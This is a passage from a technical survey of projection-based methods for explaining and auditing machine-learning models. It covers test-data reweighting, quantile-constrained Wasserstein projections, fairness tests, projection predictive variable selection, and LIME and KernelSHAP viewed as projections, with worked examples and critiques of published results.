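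A milder constraint is enough there. Holding the mean of $x_1$ at zero and raising the mean of $x_2$ by 1, with no condition on their covariance, leaves the mean output of $f = x_1$ at zero and keeps $e^{-1/0.36}$, or about 6%, of the sample. For normal inputs, this works even if the model is a non-linear function of $x_1$, because the whole distribution of $x_1$ stays the same. For other distributions, the spread or shape of $x_1$ may still change, and part of the borrowed effect can remain. In either case, the analyst has to know which inputs to hold fixed. With 13 correlated inputs, as in the Boston data, holding the other 12 means fixed is possible in principle but can lose much of a sample of 506.

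### Behaviour outside the observed data

Reweighting gives no information about inputs that the test set does not contain. Suppose that a model returns $x_1$ wherever test cases lie but an absurd value at $x_1 = -3$, $x_2 = 3$, a combination that practically never occurs when the correlation is 0.8. Its curves are identical to those of $f = x_1$. Whether that is a defect depends on where the model will be used. Bachoc and colleagues accept that their explanations lose relevance when new data follow a completely different distribution, and they leave that problem to research on transfer learning.

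They also suggest that an analyst who has a model but no data could invent a neutral test set, for instance by drawing each input uniformly between 0 and 1, and reweight that. The method still runs, but every case is now artificial and the inputs are independent, so neither argument from realism applies. For $f = x_1$, the response to a stress on $x_2$ then falls from 0.8 to zero, though the model is the same. Later adaptations based on the Wasserstein distance instead reach new values by moving the observations themselves.

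## Moving the test data: projections under the Wasserstein distance

A projection under the Wasserstein distance leaves the weight of every test case alone and changes its input values. The squared distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$W_2^2(P, Q) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi \lVert X - X' \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for carrying the mass of $P$ to the places where $Q$ has it. Moving a case twice as far costs four times as much.

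Take again the three observations 0, 1 and 2, with predictions 0, 0 and 1. Adding 0.25 to each raises their mean from 1 to 1.25 with the smallest average squared move, because uneven moves with the same average have a larger average square. The model then has to be run on 0.25, 1.25 and 2.25, since the stored predictions are for the original values. If the model predicts 1 above a threshold of 1.5, the share of positive predictions stays at one third. If the threshold is 1.2, the share rises to two thirds. Reweighting gives 0.466 in both cases because the two models agree on the original observations.

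Moving the cases therefore shows how the model behaves between and beyond the observed values, though it requires new model runs. The effective sample size doesn't shrink, because all weights stay equal. But the true outcomes of the moved cases are unknown (nobody knows what a house would have sold for with half a room more), so an analyst can track predictions but not error rates.

### Two distances, two attributions

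In the correlated-inputs example, suppose an analyst raises the mean of the ignored input, $x_2$, by 1. The average squared change in $x_2$ is at least the square of the average change, which is 1. The average squared distance moved across both inputs equals this minimum when every case moves by exactly 1 in $x_2$ and does not move in $x_1$. No prediction changes, so the ignored input gets an attribution of 0, compared with 0.8 under reweighting.

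Both methods project onto the same set, namely all distributions in which $x_2$ has mean 1. They differ only in what counts as close:

| Change in the means of $(x_1, x_2)$ | Squared Wasserstein distance | KL divergence | Change in mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0 |
| $(0.8, 1)$ | 1.64 | 0.50 | 0.8 |

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, the cases form a narrow diagonal cloud. Shifting $x_2$ alone moves the cloud off its axis into a region where the original distribution had little mass, which makes the KL divergence large. Under the Euclidean cost, any movement in $x_1$ adds to the transport cost without helping to shift $x_2$.

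Moving cases doesn't by itself guarantee the answer 0, because the effect attributed to $x_2$ depends on how distance is measured. If the squared length of a move $d$ is $d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the shortest move is $(0.8, 1)$ for every case and the output rises by 0.8 again. Analysts often transform the inputs into uncorrelated variables of equal variance before measuring distances, and those who do have chosen this distance, perhaps without noticing.

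### Constraints on quantiles

*Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a method for both learned models and engineering simulations. Two of its five authors, Gamboa and Loubes, had also worked on entropic variable projection. Il Idrissi and colleagues find KL divergence too restrictive, because a projected test set can contain only the old values and a projected density must be zero wherever the original was. They also find it hard to explain to non-specialists.

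They replace means with quantiles partly because people already state scenarios in those terms. The European Banking Authority's stress tests, for example, use percentiles of daily value-at-risk, a measure of potential losses. The other stated reason, that quantiles always exist, matters little here because $W_2$ requires finite variances, which guarantee a mean. A better reason is that several quantile constraints together control the shape of a distribution. An analyst can hold the median and the lower tail fixed and raise only the upper tail.

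Gauchy and colleagues (2022) used a third distance, the Fisher metric, which measures how easily data could distinguish two neighbouring distributions. According to Il Idrissi and colleagues, it requires regularity conditions and, in practice, often a restrictive parametric family. In the correlated-inputs example, with the covariance held fixed, it ranks shifts of the mean in the same order as KL divergence does, so it also gives 0.8.

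For a single input, write $F_P^{-1}(u)$ for the value below which a share $u$ of the cases lies. The analyst picks levels $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_K$ and target values $b_1 < \dots < b_K$. On a line, the cheapest transport plan keeps the cases in order, so the projection solves

$$\min_{Q}\ \int_0^1 \big(F_Q^{-1}(u) - F_P^{-1}(u)\big)^2\, du \quad\text{subject to}\quad F_Q^{-1}(\alpha_i) = b_i,\ \ i = 1, \dots, K .$$

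(Where a distribution has gaps, the exact condition is that $b_i$ must be one of its possible $\alpha_i$-quantiles.) Finding the projection is a least-squares problem over non-decreasing functions with a closed-form solution. Il Idrissi and colleagues imagine a country whose median wage, \$2,000, is about to fall by \$200. In the projection, everyone who earned between \$1,800 and \$2,000 earns exactly \$1,800, and nobody else's wage changes.

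That change satisfies the constraint at the smallest Wasserstein distance, but it is an absurd forecast. It also leaves the model untested on wages between \$1,800 and \$2,000. The paper therefore adds a smoothness condition that requires $F_Q^{-1}$ to be a continuous chain of non-decreasing polynomials joined at the constrained points. A polynomial is non-decreasing if its derivative is never negative, which is enforced by building the derivative from sums of squares. The coefficients of each piece can then be found separately by solving a convex problem with a unique solution. Degrees up to 7 were often sufficient in the paper's tests, but it gives no rule for choosing the degree, and its case studies went up to 9 and 12.

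### Dependence between inputs

With several inputs, each gets its own map,

$$T_j(x_j) = F_{Q_j}^{-1}\big(F_{P_j}(x_j)\big),$$

which replaces a value with the value of the same rank in the new distribution. Smooth, strictly increasing maps preserve the ranks and hence the copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes dependence separately from the individual inputs. When the copula stays the same, the squared distance is a sum of one term per input. The problem splits into separate projections, and an input without constraints doesn't move. The method thus gives the ignored input in the example an attribution of 0.

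Il Idrissi and colleagues want to preserve dependence partly to keep the perturbed data plausible, but an unchanged copula does not ensure this. In the example, $x_1$ has a standard deviation of only 0.6 at any given $x_2$. If a case moves up by 1 in $x_2$ alone, the typical $x_1$ for its $x_2$ rises by 0.8, or 1.3 standard deviations, while its own $x_1$ stays the same. A shift to the 95% quantile increases this change to 2.2 standard deviations. The correlation is still 0.8, but the whole cloud of points has moved to where the original data were sparse. Marginal averaging has a more severe form of this problem.

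### A fire extinguisher and a river

The machine-learning case study uses 15,390 attempts to put out burning fuel with sound waves. A neural network with one layer of 100 neurons correctly predicted success or failure for 94.26% of the validation cases. Il Idrissi and colleagues changed only the airflow values. They fixed the minimum, maximum and eleven quantiles from the 10% to the 60% level, and shifted the 80% quantile from 12 metres per second to values between 9.5 and 14.5. They chose this region because the network predicted success for every recorded attempt with airflow above 12.3.

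The share of predicted successes rose with the airflow. Small moves reversed some predictions near 12 metres per second, but none between 7 and 10 or between 13 and 17. A Shapley-based ranking of the inputs barely changed. We should expect some instability at any classifier's decision boundary, as the authors acknowledge, so the useful result is how narrow the unstable band was.

Airflow in these data correlates with the distance between the flame and the device. Moving only the airflow values represents a stronger blast at the same distance. Reweighting towards high airflow would also have favoured attempts made at closer range, so the resulting curve would have mixed the effects of airflow and distance.

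The second study concerns a formula for a river's highest annual water level,

$$Y = Z_v + \left(\frac{Q}{B K_s \sqrt{(Z_m - Z_v)/L}}\right)^{3/5},$$

where $Q$ is the flow, $B$ and $L$ are the river's width and length, and $Z_m$ and $Z_v$ are the upstream and downstream levels. The coefficient $K_s$ is low for a weedy riverbed and high for a smooth one. It originally ranged from 20 to 50. Il Idrissi and colleagues narrowed the range to 27.5–42.5 and widened it to 5–65, with further quantile changes to $Q$, $L$ and $Z_m$. No reweighting could produce the wider range.

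The mean, the standard deviation and the central 95% of simulated water levels stayed stable as the range widened, but the highest level rose steeply because a drop in $K_s$ from 20 to 5 multiplies the second term of the formula by $4^{3/5}$, or about 2.3. An engineer who looked only at the average would miss the rare floods that a site near the river has to withstand. The importance of $K_s$ also grew while that of $Q$ and $Z_v$ fell, although the order of the inputs stayed the same.

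### Distance from fairness as a test statistic

An auditor can use the same projection to test whether a model treats two groups alike. The auditor finds the distribution nearest to the test data on which the model would satisfy a fairness condition, and takes the distance as evidence against the model. Earlier work did this for classifiers. *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) extends the test to models with numerical outputs. Its main condition, equal means, requires the same average prediction in both groups. The projection can change a case's inputs but not its group, because changing the group has infinite transport cost.

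For a linear model $f(x) = \rho^\top x + \sigma$, their closed-form statistic simplifies to

$$\mathcal{T} = \frac{p_0\, p_1\, D^2}{\lVert \rho \rVert^2},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the data and $D$ is the difference between their average predictions. Take $f = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and two groups of equal size with $D = 2$. Every case has to move by 0.2 in the direction of the coefficients, by 0.12 in $x_1$ and 0.16 in $x_2$. This changes each prediction by $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and the groups meet in the middle.

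If the model is fair, $N\mathcal{T}$ follows a scaled chi-square distribution in large samples, where $N$ is the number of cases. With the scale from the paper's general theorem, the linear test statistic is the square of the large-sample $t$-statistic comparing the two groups' predictions. The projection thus adds a measure of distance and a direction of repair, but no statistical evidence beyond the $t$-test. The paper's shortcut for the scale in the linear case wrongly uses the average squared prediction in place of the variance, which makes the scale too large, so the test rejects too rarely.

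In simulations with 40 to 160 cases, Li and colleagues compared their test with a permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels many times. Their test took 2.66 seconds on average, and the permutation test took 35.92. Their test produced fewer false alarms at every significance level but detected unfairness slightly less often in small samples. A permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate near the chosen level, so the new test's rate is below that level. The faulty scale would lower the rate in this way if the simulations used it.

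The first application concerns final grades, from 0 to 20, in Portuguese secondary schools. Six regression models were trained without gender or earlier grades as inputs. In mathematics, none showed a significant gap between girls and boys, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.72. In Portuguese, all six had p-values of 0.03 or less. Five predicted higher average grades for girls, by 0.25 to 0.38 points, and the sixth, a lasso regression, predicted a higher average for boys, by 0.07 points. The equal-means condition ignores students' actual grades, so a perfectly accurate model fails it whenever the groups' true averages differ.

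Li and colleagues divided the areas in the Boston Housing data by air pollution and found significant gaps in predicted prices at all three pollution thresholds. They then moved the data until the gap closed, and ranked the inputs by how much each contributed to closing it. The share of lower-status residents came first, at 0.156 in the high-pollution areas, followed by distance to employment centres at 0.016. They interpret the leading inputs as drivers of the unfairness.

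The ranking can't support that reading. Each input moves in proportion to its coefficient, and the score multiplies the move by the coefficient again, so the inputs are ranked by their squared coefficients. Any other division of the areas, even a random one, would give the same ranking. In the example with $f = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, suppose the groups differ only in $x_1$. The projection still assigns 64% of the correction to $x_2$, whereas multiplying each coefficient by the difference in group averages would assign the whole gap to $x_1$. The scores also depend on units, because measuring an input in units a hundred times larger multiplies its squared coefficient by 10,000.

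### Fairness and usefulness together

A model can be fair and useless, for example by giving everyone the same score. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, therefore test two conditions at once. Let $\pi_a(x)$ be the probability that a person with inputs $x$ in group $a$ receives some treatment, such as a loan. The expected utility must be at least $r$, and the disparity at most $\epsilon$:

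$$\int_0^1 \big|\,\mathbb{Q}(\pi_1(X) > \tau) - \mathbb{Q}(\pi_0(X) > \tau)\,\big|\, d\tau \leq \epsilon .$$

The integral averages the gap over all decision thresholds $\tau$. The test statistic is $N$ times the squared distance to the nearest input distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ that meets both conditions. Its critical value comes from an upper bound, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level in large samples. The utility calculation also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the treatment and its outcome.

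The disparity formula applies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ to the same population. If a lender's model never receives gender, then $\pi_1 = \pi_0$ and the disparity is zero, even if women get far fewer loans because their recorded incomes are lower. The equal-means condition compares actual women with actual men, so this lender would fail it. Chen and colleagues treat their formula as equivalent to strong demographic parity, under which a person's score must be independent of their group. The two are equivalent only if the other inputs are also independent of the group. The dispute over correlated inputs therefore also affects the choice of fairness definition, whatever distance the auditor uses.

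Their simulation concerns a pricing policy for younger and older customers, with $\pi_a(x) = \theta_a x$ for a click rate $x$ between 0 and 1 and $\theta_0 = 1 - \theta_1$. They report that, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the statistic increases as $r$ rises from 1.2 to 2.8. The published numbers don't allow this. At the mildest setting, $\theta_1 = 0.55$, the disparity is 0.1 times the average click rate, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ the average can be at most 0.1. The expected utility is then below 0.9, and no distribution reaches even the lowest threshold of 1.2. The true distance is therefore infinite throughout, so the curves must come from a different utility scale or a computational artefact.

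Chen and colleagues trained logistic and support-vector classifiers on three real datasets, covering criminal defendants, heart patients and drug use, and varied the regularisation (the penalty on large coefficients). Stronger regularisation made the classifiers less accurate and the test less likely to reject the hypothesis that they were fair. Heavy penalties pull everyone's score towards the same value, which reduces any gap between groups but also makes the scores less informative.

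## Projecting a model onto a simpler model

Analysts can also replace the model with the closest surrogate from a simpler family, such as linear functions of a few inputs. Unlike the methods so far, which change the test data and keep the original model, this approach keeps the data unchanged.

### Keeping the predictions

Statisticians developed this kind of projection to shorten regression models. Dennis Lindley (1968) studied linear regression for cases where some inputs would be unavailable at prediction time. Constantinos Goutis and Christian Robert (1998), and then Jérôme Dupuis and Robert (2003), generalised the approach with KL divergence. For each case $x_i$, the full model with parameters $\theta_*$ gives a probability distribution over outcomes $y$. The projection picks the parameters $\theta$ of the smaller model that stay closest to those distributions on average:

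$$\theta_\perp = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x_i, \theta_*)\,\Vert\, p(y \mid x_i, \theta)\big).$$

The candidate is the second argument of the divergence, so this is a moment projection, whereas entropic variable projection is an information projection. *Using reference models in variable selection* (2020) points out that minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the expected log-probability that the smaller model gives to outcomes drawn from the full one. This is maximum likelihood with the full model's predictions in place of the observed outcomes, which do not appear in the formula.

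Goutis and Robert worked with Bayesian models, which express uncertainty about the parameters as a probability distribution, the posterior. Software represents the posterior by many draws of the full set of parameters, and the method projects each draw separately. Suppose that two inputs have correlation 0.8 and that two draws for their coefficients are $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(1.1, -0.1)$. Projecting a linear model with coefficients $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ onto the second input alone gives $0.8\beta_1 + \beta_2$, so the projected draws are 0.82 and 0.78. These are closer together than the original coefficients because the two draws make similar predictions, even though they divide the effect between the inputs differently.

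Averaging the minimised divergence over the draws gives the projection's total loss, $\delta$. Dupuis and Robert compared it with the loss of a null model $M_0$ that uses no inputs, and called the result relative explanatory power:

$$1 - \frac{\delta(M \Vert M_s)}{\delta(M \Vert M_0)} .$$

The explanatory power of a smaller model $M_s$ is 1 if $M_s$ reproduces the full model $M$ exactly and 0 if it does no better than the null model. One proposal is to choose the simplest model that keeps enough of this power, for example 90%.

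### From KL divergence to least squares

For two normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and means $\mu_i$ and $m_i$, the KL divergence is $(\mu_i - m_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2$ fixed, minimising its average means fitting the surrogate's means to the full model's by least squares. If the surrogate is linear and the matrix $X$ holds its inputs, then

$$\beta_\perp = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \mu .$$

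The fitted values $X\beta_\perp$ are the orthogonal projection of the predictions $\mu$ onto the column space of $X$. Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari (2018), in *Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems*, stress that $\mu$ can come from any model, including a neural network or a complex simulation. They also estimate the surrogate's noise variance, which equals the full model's average predictive variance plus the mean squared difference between $\mu$ and $X\beta_\perp$. The surrogate's noise therefore includes variation that the full model explains but the surrogate cannot.

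For yes/no outcomes, the KL problem is a logistic regression on the full model's probabilities, and it no longer matches least squares. If the full model gives a probability of 0.50 and the surrogate gives 0.41, the squared error is 0.0081 and the KL divergence is 0.016. If the full model gives 0.10 and the surrogate gives 0.01, the squared error is the same but the KL divergence is 0.144, because a surrogate that gives an outcome a probability near zero incurs a large log loss when that outcome occurs.

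### Fitting to predictions and fitting to data

A simpler model could also be fitted to the original outcomes instead of the full model's predictions. Both methods give the same coefficients when the full model is an ordinary least-squares fit and the simpler one uses a subset of its inputs, because projecting onto a subspace and then onto a smaller one inside it is the same as projecting onto the smaller one directly.

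Refitting the smaller model to the data and projecting the full model onto it give different results when the full model has learned something that the smaller one could not learn from the same data, or has missed a pattern in the data. Suppose the real outcome is $x_1 + x_3$, with independent inputs, and the full model has learned only $x_1$. Refitting gives $x_3$ a coefficient of 1, which matches the real outcome. Projection gives it 0 because the full model does not use $x_3$, so the projected coefficient is the correct one for explaining the model.

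Piironen and colleagues focus more on prediction, where fitting to the full model's predictions helps by filtering out noise. They simulate 30 cases with 500 inputs, 150 of which depend on a hidden signal. The outcome is that signal plus an equal amount of noise. At their middle setting, a relevant input has a correlation of 0.71 with the signal but only 0.50 with the outcome, and with so few cases an irrelevant input easily reaches 0.2 by chance. Ranking the inputs by their correlation with a good model's predictions separated relevant from irrelevant inputs much better than ranking them by their correlation with the outcome. When the relevant inputs had correlations above about 0.4 with one another, this ranking was nearly as good as one based on the signal itself.

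The benefit depends on the full model, or "reference model", being good. If it is wrong, the projection faithfully passes on its errors.

### Choosing which inputs to keep

Aki Vehtari and his co-workers combined these parts into projection predictive variable selection, a method used to look for the smallest set of inputs that preserves the reference model's predictions. *Advances in projection predictive inference* (McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson et al., 2023) describes the current workflow. Forward search starts with no inputs and, at each step, adds the one that brings the projected model closest to the reference. With $p$ inputs, this takes $p(p+1)/2 + 1$ projections. For 13 inputs, that is 92 projections, compared with 8,192 for trying every subset.

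A lasso search is faster when there are many inputs. The lasso is a regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. The search records the order in which inputs enter as the penalty falls. To save time, it can also group the posterior draws into about 20 clusters and project each cluster once.

The search produces an order but does not determine where to stop. To decide that, the analyst uses cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data and scores each model by the log-probability it assigns to the held-back outcomes. McLatchie and colleagues choose the smallest model whose estimated total score is at most 4 below the reference model's, or within one standard error of it. They prefer the first rule but do not publish the experiments that led them to prefer it.

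Scoring submodels on the same data used to search for them overstates how well they predict. In one example, a reference model predicted body fat from 13 measurements of 251 people. Submodels with more than about five measurements appeared to predict better than the reference model, although they only approximated it. Repeating the whole search inside each round of cross-validation corrects this bias but takes far more computing time.

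Strongly correlated inputs make the result harder to interpret. McLatchie and colleagues simulated 100 inputs in blocks of five, with correlation 0.9 inside each block, and gave nonzero weight to every input in three of the blocks. The selected model needs only one or two inputs from each relevant block. With equal weights, a single input keeps $(1 + 4 \times 0.9)/5$, or 92%, of what its block contributes. The other four then drop out, even though the reference model uses them just as much. An input's absence from the selected model is therefore no evidence that the reference model ignores it, and McLatchie and colleagues see no clear advantage in using the method to find *all* relevant inputs.

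To check which inputs could stand in for one another, one projects the reference model onto each input alone. The distance between two inputs is 1 minus the absolute correlation between their two sets of predictions. A tree diagram of these distances shows which inputs could replace each other. In the simulation, it recovered the blocks of five inputs.

Projection can also make coefficients look more certain than they should. This happened when an overfitted reference model with 95 inputs was projected onto the 15 relevant ones, because some of the reference model's uncertainty moved into the noise term. A better prior (the assumption about parameters that a Bayesian model starts from) fixed the problem in a separate simulation.

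The method now covers more than linear regression. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) extended it to Gaussian processes, a flexible class of non-linear models. *Projection Predictive Inference for Generalized Linear and Additive Multilevel Models* (Catalina, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2020) extended it to models that handle grouped observations and fit smooth curves. The reference model can also use different inputs from the surrogate. McLatchie and colleagues had 5,966 measurements for each of 102 patients. They built a cancer model on 101 combinations of the measurements, then projected it onto the individual measurements.

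In *To select or not to select*, Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) argue that overfitting usually comes from priors that allow absurd predictions as the number of inputs grows, and that correcting the prior makes it safe to keep every input. They simulated data with 100 or 200 cases and 50 inputs, 15 of which mattered. Predictions deteriorated as inputs were added under independent normal priors, but not under a prior on the total share of variance explained. Projection also reached excellent accuracy with fewer inputs, and they still recommend it when a smaller model is needed for cost or explainability.

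They add that the better prior improves the projection search itself. The main experiment does not test this, because all its projections started from a reference model with the better prior.

### LIME as a weighted projection

LIME's weights, which favour perturbed copies that resemble the original input, define an inner product between functions,

$$\langle f, g\rangle_\pi = \sum_z \pi_x(z)\, f(z)\, g(z),$$

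and LIME's loss is the squared length of $f - g$ under it. Without the complexity penalty, the surrogate is therefore the orthogonal projection of $f$ onto the linear functions of the zeros and ones that record which parts of the input remain. For a text, the remainder being at right angles means that the surrogate's weighted errors sum to zero over all the copies, and also over the copies that contain any particular word.

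If a sparsity constraint allows at most $K$ nonzero coefficients, a closest surrogate still exists, and projecting it again changes nothing. But the permitted surrogates no longer form a subspace, so the explanation of a sum of two models need not be the sum of their explanations. Fitting with a lasso penalty is not a projection, because repeating it can change the result. With one standardised input, it might shrink a coefficient from 1 to 0.9, and a second application would shrink it to 0.8. The explanation of a model that was already linear and sparse would therefore understate its coefficients. Piironen and colleagues avoid this by using the lasso only to order the inputs and then projecting without a penalty.

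### KernelSHAP and a calculation with two inputs

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, computes Shapley values by the same kind of fit. Here the object to project is $v(S)$, the output when only the inputs in the coalition $S$ are present. The simpler set contains the additive functions $\phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i$, and the fit minimises

$$\sum_{0 < |S| < n} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2 .$$

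The weight would be infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the surrogate has to match $v$ exactly on both. With two inputs this leaves $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing)$, plus two squared errors with weight ½ each. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

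which is the Shapley value.

Take the earlier function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. The output is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. LIME can use the same four outputs with weights that fall with distance from the original, say 1 for both inputs present, ½ for one and ¼ for none:

| Inputs present | Model's output | LIME surrogate | KernelSHAP surrogate |
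|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.44 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| both | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| **Attribution to each input** | | **0.67** | **0.50** |

LIME and KernelSHAP project the same function onto additive functions, and their attributions differ only because they weight the errors differently. LIME gives more weight to errors near the original input, while KernelSHAP uses weights that guarantee that the attributions add up to the change in output.

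In the correlated-inputs example, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, conditional averaging gives $v$ the values 0, 1, 1.6 and 1. The fit returns the familiar attributions of 0.2 and 0.8. It also misses badly: the surrogate gives 0.2 when only $x_1$ is known, where $v$ is 1, and 0.8 when only $x_2$ is known, where $v$ is 1.6. With marginal averaging the values are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the surrogate fits them exactly with attributions of 1 and 0. Conditional averaging has turned a model with no interaction into a game with a large one, and a bare list of Shapley values hides the misfit. (The functional ANOVA decomposition keeps interactions as separate terms.)

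The 1.6 came from projecting $f$ onto $x_2$, and an exact calculation needs one such projection for every subset of the inputs. For linear models, *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) derives the coefficients of all the submodels from those of the full model. If $\mu$ holds the full model's coefficients, $Q$ is their precision matrix and $Z$ is the orthogonal projector that removes the excluded inputs, the submodel's coefficients are approximately

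$$Z\,(ZQZ + \varepsilon I)^{-1} Z\,Q\,\mu$$

for a small $\varepsilon$. In the example $\mu = (1, 0)$, and $Q$ is proportional to the correlation matrix. Excluding $x_1$ gives $(0, 0.8)$, since $Q$ carries the correlation over to $x_2$.

### A local surrogate for uncertain predictions

Peltola (2018), in *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections*, combined LIME with the projection of Goutis and Robert. His method, KL-LIME, draws $N$ perturbed copies $z_i$ of the input and solves, for each posterior draw $\theta^{(l)}$,

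$$\hat\phi^{(l)} = \arg\min_\phi\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid z_i, \theta^{(l)})\,\Vert\, p(y \mid z_i', \phi)\big) + \Omega(\phi),$$

where $z_i'$ is the simplified version of the copy and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The result is a collection of surrogates, one per draw. Their average is the explanation, and their spread shows how far the model's own uncertainty affects it. Swapping squared error for KL divergence also lets the same recipe handle class labels, counts or survival times.

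Peltola tested the method on a convolutional network that tells 3s from 8s in the MNIST digits with about 99.2% accuracy. He drew 100 approximate posterior samples using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. For each image he made 1,000 copies with random pixels erased and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty as the surrogate. In one image, the network had mistaken an 8 for a 3. As the surrogate used more pixels, its relative explanatory power rose and then levelled off near 0.85, so a surrogate of this form could not fully reproduce the network's behaviour even around a single image. At a power of 0.8, the left side of the upper loop counted towards an 8, as one would expect, and strokes on the right counted towards a 3. The explanation varied most on the left side of the loop.

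In the other example, the network misclassified a 3 as an 8, and the explanation highlighted a long curve at the lower left. Two images can illustrate the method but not test it, and the design limits what either could reveal. The copies are made only by removing ink, so a pixel that is blank in the original is blank in all 1,000 copies, and the data contain no information about its effect. Yet a 3 differs from an 8 largely in lacking strokes on the left. If the network relies on blank space there, this surrogate cannot show it.

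### Summaries based on the Wasserstein distance

*Interpretable Model Summaries Using the Wasserstein Distance* (Dunipace and Trippa, 2020) uses the Wasserstein distance to measure the gap between the full model's predictions and the simpler model's. Unlike KL divergence, this distance stays finite when the two sets of predictions have no values in common, as is typical of finite samples. It also applies when the uncertainty comes from refitting a model to resampled data instead of from a posterior.

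In Dunipace and Trippa's general method, SLIM-a, the change of distance has a limited effect. Each draw of the full model gets its own surrogate, so the optimal transport plan pairs every surrogate with the draw it was fitted to. With squared distances, the problem is again least squares for each draw. Dunipace and Trippa note that this coincides with the KL projection for Bayesian models with normal outcomes. Other powers of the distance give different surrogates, for example by minimising the largest error instead of the average squared error.

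The second method, SLIM-p, applies only to linear models with too many terms to read. It selects which terms to switch off and keeps the original coefficients for the rest. In a toy example, the coefficients are roughly $(-0.1, -0.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5)$ and the case to explain is $(100, 90, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$. The first two terms contribute $-10$ and $-18$, and the other three contribute about 0.04 together, so the two inputs with the smallest coefficients account for almost the whole prediction.

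To report the fit, they defined a Wasserstein $R^2$, which replaces the KL losses in relative explanatory power with Wasserstein distances. They applied it to a survival model for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The model summed 50 decision trees and used data on 157 patients. A much simpler additive summary had a Wasserstein $R^2$ of 0.85 on the training patients, 0.82 on 15 others and 0.82 around a single test patient. These figures measure agreement with the tree model, so they would be just as high if the tree model predicted survival badly.

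### The ignored input

In the correlated-inputs example, a linear surrogate that can use both inputs recovers the coefficients 1 and 0. A surrogate that uses only $x_2$, the input the original model ignores, has the coefficient 0.8. Its mean squared error is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, compared with 1 for the null model, so with a fixed noise variance it keeps 64% of the explanatory power.

SLIM-p gives a different answer because it cannot change coefficients. Switching off $x_1$ leaves $0 \times x_2$, so $x_2$, which the model ignores, explains nothing. Dropping terms without refitting is the oblique projection from the first section, while refitting the remaining coefficient is the orthogonal projection.

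The 64% figure also depends on how noise is treated. If the surrogate's variance is also fitted, as in Piironen and colleagues' version, the loss becomes $\tfrac12\log(1 + D/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the mean squared error. The coefficient is still 0.8, but the share falls to 56% for $\sigma^2 = 1$ and to 22% for $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. Shares from models with different noise levels are therefore hard to compare.

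A high share means that someone who knows only the surrogate can predict the model's output well, on average, for cases like those used in the fit. It does not mean that the model uses the surrogate's inputs. If the correlation were 0.95 instead of 0.8, a surrogate built only on the input the model ignores would have a share of just over 90% and pass Dupuis and Robert's example threshold.

The share also does not measure how well the surrogate predicts real outcomes, and Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, call it an unreliable indicator of this. The reference model is never perfect, so a surrogate that differs from it may predict equally well.

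Selecting the surrogate's inputs from all the available inputs works in the example, because $x_1$ keeps 100% and $x_2$ only 64%, but it can fail when the model uses several inputs. Suppose the model returns $x_1 + x_3$, where the two are independent, and an ignored input $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with their sum. Alone, $x_1$ or $x_3$ keeps 50% and $x_2$ keeps 64%, so forward search picks the ignored input first. Adding $x_1$ brings the share to about 74%, although the pair $x_1$ and $x_3$ would have reached 100%. The coefficient of $x_2$ drops to zero only when all three inputs are in the surrogate, and an analyst who wants a short explanation may well stop before then.

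McLatchie and colleagues' tree diagram shows that $x_2$ makes predictions similar to those of the other inputs, but not which of these inputs the model uses. To find out, one has to change the inputs separately and run the model again, or fit a surrogate that includes them all.

### The choice of neighbourhood

Which surrogate is closest to a model depends on the cases used to compare them. Dunipace and Trippa illustrate this with the curve $\cos(\pi x) + 0.5x$. The best straight line over the range from −1 to 5 has a slope of $+0.5$ and accounts for 60% of the curve's variance. Between 2 and 3, the best line has a slope of $-1.93$ and accounts for 98%. The slope of the curve at the midpoint, 2.5, is $-2.64$. An analyst could truthfully report that the output rises with $x$ or that it falls, depending on the range, and the line that accounts for more of the variance applies to a much smaller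 range.

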